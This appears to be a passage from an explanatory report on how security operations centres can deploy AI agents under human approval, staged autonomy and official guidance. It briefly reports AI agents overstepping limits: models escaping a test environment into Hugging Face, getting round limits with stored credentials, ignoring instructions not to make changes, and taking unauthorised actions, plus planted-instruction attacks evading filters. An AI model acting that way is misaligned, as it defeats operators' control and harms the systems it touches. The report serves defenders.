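A SOC could require approval for only the 30 most disruptive actions instead of all 300. The analyst would then have 16 minutes for each, which is more than the median time that two of the three main users took in the university SOC. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account was "not a big deal", because an administrator could unlock it the next day.

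Suppose that 270 of the 300 requests are to isolate laptops and 30 are to isolate servers, and that one in ten of each is a mistake. Mistakenly isolating a laptop does 1 unit of harm, and mistakenly isolating a server does 100. If hurried reviewers check every request and stop half of the mistakes, the rest do 13.5 units of harm for laptops and 150 for servers, or 163.5 in total. If the agent instead isolates laptops without asking, all 27 laptop mistakes take effect and do 27 units of harm. If reviewers with 16 minutes per request then stop 80% of the server mistakes, the rest do 60 units of harm and the total falls to 87.

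The improvement depends entirely on reviewers using the extra time to stop more of the server mistakes. If they still stopped only half, the total would be 177 units, slightly more than when they reviewed everything. The pathology study gives some reason to doubt that extra time would help, since time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled the experts. But those experts already had the image in front of them, whereas a SOC analyst can use extra time to fetch evidence that the agent never looked at.

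Bono's trial more directly supports being selective about what people review. He calculated what would happen if analysts saw only the emails that the agent called malicious and the agent closed the rest. With a faultless agent, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. If the agent missed a fifth of malicious emails and a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong, they would still find five times as many. In that case, the agent and analysts together would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone, but this difference could be due to chance.

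Bono concludes that reviewing the "safe" verdicts adds little because analysts mostly agree with them. That is a fair argument when analysts have too much to read, but analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the wrong "safe" verdicts. They couldn't do that if the agent closed those emails itself. A SOC could instead have analysts recheck some of the closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict. Analysts in the trial who worked without the verdict missed only 17%.

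A SOC can also test its own approvers by adding a few requests that it knows are wrong to the queue, as Bono did with emails, and counting how many they approve. It would need to make sure that approving these requests changes nothing. If approvers accept most of them when they have 96 seconds but refuse most when they have 16 minutes, the SOC has good reason to ask for fewer approvals.

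## Official guidance on deploying agents in stages

Security agencies advise organisations to give an agent harmless work first and extend its powers only as it proves reliable. This advice is expert judgement from agencies that see intrusions companies never make public, but they seldom say which incidents or tests led to a particular recommendation. A team with three days to repair a flaw can't follow all the advice, so it needs to know which parts matter most.

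### The Five Eyes guidance

The fullest official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The directorate, which is Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published it on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies: CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance covers agents in every kind of work and sorts their risks into five groups:

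- Privilege: the agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity or gets it to use its access for them.
- Design and configuration: for example, the system checks a permission only when it starts up and keeps honouring it after it should have lapsed.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
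- Structure: agents and tools depend on one another, so one error spreads.
- Accountability: nobody can work out afterwards which agent or decision caused the result.

In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an agent that installs updates has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The patching is legitimate, but the agent could not have destroyed the evidence in the logs if it had lacked permission to alter them.

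The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They advise widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. A person should approve any action where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records, and the agent should have no part in deciding which actions need approval. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

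The six agencies wrote the guidance together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate findings would be. They illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and refer readers mostly to standards and other guidance. They also recommend more than 100 practices but say little about which to adopt first.

The agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's result and that evaluations only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". This makes their own advice hard to follow, because an organisation is supposed to extend an agent's autonomy based on evidence that nobody can yet reliably produce. Working in stages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If an agent can isolate only one laptop at a time, for example, its owner can learn from its mistakes without having predicted them.

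Britain's NCSC has since added to the advice. In a summary that New Business reprinted, the agency asks organisations to consider whether a simpler process or ordinary automation would do the job and, before connecting an agent to real systems, to name the person who can stop it. In August, after several AI models had taken actions that nobody authorised, it published interim advice for people who build or run agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the NCSC warned against relying only on the safeguards built into a model and said formal guidance would replace the interim advice.

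### The Australian papers on AI in defence

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is more encouraging, because it focuses on how AI can help defenders in their work. AI could combine alerts and logs into one account of an incident, or rank patches by severity, available exploits and the operational damage an attack would do. During simultaneous incidents, it could carry out several response procedures in parallel "at machine speed".

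The directorate still wants a person to approve actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Read literally, these two rules conflict when an agent isolates a laptop, which changes the laptop's state but is narrow and reversible. The sensible reading is that a manager can approve laptop isolation once, as a type of action, while a person approves each riskier action when it comes up.

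The directorate also tells buyers not to rely on vendors' claims and demonstrations alone. It says they should test a tool on their own systems with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, and rehearse how the team would carry on if the tool failed. The experiments support this advice. Nakajima's results depended heavily on the analyst's wording, and a buyer has no reason to expect a vendor's demonstration to use the same wording as the buyer's analysts.

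In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026), the directorate responded by calling agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but repeated that their autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". The directorate didn't say what error rate would justify giving agents more autonomy, so each organisation has to decide that for itself. One way is to use the earlier threshold rule, which compares the harm from a wrong action with the damage that waiting allows.

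### Five factors for judging an automated action

Chismon's September post for the NCSC offers a way to judge single actions. Martin lists its five factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In plain terms, they correspond to these questions:

- Reach: how many machines or people would the action affect?
- Impact: how much harm would it do if it were wrong?
- Criticality: how much does the organisation depend on the affected system?
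- Predictability: how well can anyone foresee what the action will do?
- Reversibility: how quickly and completely can someone undo it?

Four of these five factors affect *C*, the harm done by a wrong action in the threshold rule. The fifth, predictability, affects how far a team can trust its estimate of *C* or of the chance that the action is right. None of them covers *D*, the extra damage done while the agent waits for a person. A team that scored only these factors would nearly always find it safer to wait, even while an intruder was copying its files, so it also needs to ask how much damage a delay would do.

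### Four tasks under a three-day deadline

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the remote-access gateway that an agency's staff use to connect from home, and CISA's directive requires the agency to deal with it within three days. The three days include weekends, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a report from the Taiwanese technology site iThome. The security team is considering using an agent for four tasks.

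| Factor | Summarising threat reports | Ranking affected machines | Isolating a laptop | Installing the fix on the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Analysts who read the summary | Every machine on the list | One laptop | Everyone working from home |
| Impact of a mistake | Analysts look in the wrong place | A dangerous machine waits too long | One person cannot work | Remote work stops |
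| Criticality | No live system | That of the machine ranked too low | Usually low | High |
| Predictability | Fair, unless a report contains planted text | Good for fixed rules, poorer for judging exposure | Good, since the effect is the same each time | Poor until someone tests the fix on the same settings |
| Reversibility | Read the original | Change the order, unless an intruder got in first | Reconnect it in moments | Depends on a tested way back |
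| Suitable autonomy | Works alone | Works alone, but cannot lower a machine's priority | Acts alone, within a limit | Prepares the work for a person to approve |

Chismon recommends summarising as the starting point. It is low-risk only if analysts can easily check the summary, since planted text can distort it. Someone should still read the manufacturer's notice about the gateway in full, which might take 20 minutes.

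Ranking machines doesn't change them either, but a mistake can do as much harm as closing a real alert, because an exposed server at the bottom of the list stays open to attackers. Under the directive, four yes-or-no answers determine each deadline, so a short script can calculate it. The agent is more useful for checking whether outsiders can reach a machine, which may mean comparing firewall rules with old network diagrams. It could move a machine up the list if it found signs of exposure, but would have to ask a person before moving one down.

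The agent in the earlier example easily passed the threshold for isolating a laptop. The team could let it isolate up to five laptops an hour on its own, with a list of laptops it may not isolate, such as the one that runs the warehouse's label printers.

The gateway fix does badly on all five factors. The agency may also have to save evidence of a break-in before anyone installs the fix. An agent can still do much of the work by comparing the gateway's settings with the manufacturer's notes, trying the fix on a spare gateway and drafting the change request. Taking half an hour to reach a person who can approve the installation would use less than 1% of the 72 hours.

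### Preparations that can be shortened

In an observation-only trial, the agent recommends actions while people keep doing the work, and the team compares the two. Such trials often last weeks because the team waits for new alerts. The team can instead replay old alerts that analysts have already judged. In the earlier example, automatic isolation of laptops stopped being worthwhile when the agent misjudged about 5% of harmless alerts. Suppose the team replays 200 harmless alerts and accepts the agent if it misjudges at most four. An agent with a 5% error rate would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would pass about 95% of the time. At a minute per alert, the test takes less than four hours.

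The team can't learn about missed attacks from the replay, so it should add simulated attacks, some with planted text. It also learns little about repairs, because replaying an old alert doesn't show what a change would have done to a live system.

The team can also shorten a staged release without abandoning it. Suppose 2,000 laptops need a fix as well. The team could install it on 20, wait two hours, install it on 200, wait two more hours and then do the rest. The waits add four hours, and a fix that stopped every laptop from starting would disable 20 instead of 2,000. The team wouldn't find a fault that appears only in the monthly payroll run within two hours, but it probably wouldn't find it within two days either.

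A team with only one gateway can't update 1% of its gateways first, so it would have to try the update on a spare or a test copy. If it has two gateways, it can update one and move a few volunteers to it before moving everyone else.

### Preparations that should stay

Four other preparations limit the damage from an agent's mistake, whatever caused it. They are therefore most valuable when the team has had little time to test the agent, which is also when the team will be most tempted to skip them.

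The first is a tested way to return to the old version. Before changing the live gateway, the team should restore that version on a spare gateway and time how long it takes. An untested backup may be incomplete. Restoring the old version also brings back the flaw, so the plan has to include taking the gateway off the internet.

Limited privileges take time to arrange, and a hurried team may give the agent an administrator's account to save an hour. The agent's worst mistake could then do much more damage, because it would no longer be confined to the gateway. Limits can also fail. In its August advice, the NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them, Infosecurity Magazine reports, and OpenAI's agent got around its own limits by finding stored credentials. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and blocking network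 connections unless the task needs them.

The team also needs to log the agent's actions where the agent can't alter the log, so that anyone checking the gateway for a break-in can tell the agent's changes from an intruder's.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the network and to the model. Stopping it halfway through an update may leave the gateway unusable, which is another reason to have a way to undo its changes. A supervisor may also react too late. If an agent isolated a machine every two seconds, it would isolate 150 before a supervisor who took five minutes to react could stop it. An automatic limit on the number of actions, like the one on laptop isolations, would stop it sooner.

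### How much evidence supports the advice

Restricting an agent's tools has the strongest support, though that support comes more from logic than from measurement. Telling an agent not to make changes is a poor substitute, because one of the models in Shah's trials often ignored that instruction.

Support for human approval is mixed. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict missed the malicious email far more often than analysts working without AI. The Australian Signals Directorate lists over-reliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks, and suggests asking vendors how they prevent analysts from trusting the AI too readily. Approval is still worth having for the gateway because the approver can ask for the results from the spare, but it would add little for 300 laptops in one shift.

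Some of the agencies' advice is less well supported by the evidence. The joint guidance recommends filters for planted instructions, but the filters that Shah tested missed nearly all the planted text inside logs. It also proposes having a second agent check the first. Results from Tsegai and colleagues and from Tenet suggest that this helps only if the second agent examines the evidence independently.

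The case for increasing agents' autonomy in stages rests on an analogy with ordinary software releases. CrowdStrike's 2024 outage shows how much harm a staged release can prevent when every machine receives the same file. The analogy is imperfect, because an agent may act differently on each machine. Nobody appears to have compared SOCs that extended an agent's powers gradually with SOCs that extended them all at once. Gradual deployment is therefore a more reliable way to limit the harm from early mistakes than to predict later ones.

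The advice on backups, records and emergency stops also comes from ordinary IT practice, but the lack of published experiments matters less for this advice because a team can test in an afternoon whether its own backup restores and its emergency stop works.

### The objection that low-risk work is not urgent

A security manager might object that if agents may do only low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports, the urgent work of stopping attackers still falls to people, and there are too few of them. The wording of the joint guidance strengthens this objection. An agent that sorts a SOC's alerts may read staff emails and sign-in records, which are sensitive, so a literal reading of "non-sensitive" would rule out even triage.

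The agencies don't seem to intend to limit agents to low-risk tasks. The same document recommends human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took part in them. The directorate's paper on cyber defence also gives triage across sign-in, laptop and network records as an example of good use. "Low-risk tasks first" is a better rule than "low-risk tasks only", and the directorate phrased its advice that way in July.

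Much of the urgent work is also low-risk if the team splits it into separate tasks. Suppose the team needs 20 hours to find every affected machine and read the manufacturers' notices, ten hours to test the fix and one hour to install it. An agent that cut the searching and reading to five hours would save 15 hours. Letting it install the fix without approval might save another half-hour. The real proportions will vary, but finding machines and gathering facts often takes far longer than installing the fix.

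The objection is stronger at night and in small organisations. If an intruder can spread within half an hour and nobody is on duty until eight, staff will read the report of an agent that can only advise too late to stop the spread. The organisation can deal with this by agreeing beforehand on a few reversible actions. It might let an agent or a fixed rule isolate laptops at any hour, and disconnect the gateway if attackers are known to be exploiting it and nobody answers the phone within 30 minutes. Disconnecting the gateway would be expensive, but staff could reconnect it in the morning, whereas an untested fix might be harder to undo.

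In joint guidance described by CISA, agencies recommend similar preparation for power stations and other essential services. Operators should map their critical connections, build points where they can separate systems, write plans for isolating them step by step, and test those plans regularly. The guidance concerns industrial equipment and a major crisis, but an office network would benefit from the same preparation. If MalwareTech is right that departments lose hours discussing what to disconnect, deciding in advance would save more time than using a faster agent.

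### Whether fast repair and slow adoption conflict

CISA helped write the May guidance and issued its repair directive 40 days later. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, also encouraged all of the agency's partners to adopt similar rules for repairing flaws. In June, NCSC New Zealand, another of the six agencies, published *Frontier AI* (2026) on the growing risk from flaws that AI discovers. It told defenders that effective security controls remained their best protection.

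Most organisations can follow both the directive and the guidance. The directive sets a time limit for dealing with the flaw, and the guidance covers AI agents, which are one possible way to meet it. An agency can also meet the limit with ordinary update software or by taking the machine off the internet. CISA also tells agencies to defer lower-risk repairs, which should free some people for the urgent ones.

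Agencies also had 180 days before the new limits took effect, long enough to run an agent in observation mode, let it isolate a few laptops and rehearse restoring a gateway. The October order on PHP, which DiMolfetta reported on a Tuesday, gave agencies until that Thursday. A team could use an agent it had already tested in those two days, but had little time to introduce a new one. The NCSC similarly plans to test Cyber Shield with government and infrastructure defenders in "targeted areas" before offering it more widely, according to Muncaster.

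The deadline and the guidance conflict for an organisation that can't finish in time by hand and can't switch its systems off. Suppose an agency has 40 gateways at remote offices, three technicians and a public service that has to stay open. It may have to either miss the deadline or let an agent install the fix. The least bad option is probably for a technician to let the agent install the fix at one office, check the result and then approve larger groups, with all four lasting preparations in place. That follows the guidance's advice on phases and approval but breaks its rule about low-risk tasks.

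Another difference is that the directive binds federal agencies, while the guidance on agents is voluntary. Agencies must report their progress on each flaw, but a team need not report that it skipped its trial or gave the agent an administrator's account. A manager under pressure can therefore expect questions about a missed deadline but perhaps none about a badly prepared agent, at least until it breaks something. CISA could reduce this imbalance by asking agencies to report which urgent repairs an agent made and whether they had tested a way to undo them.
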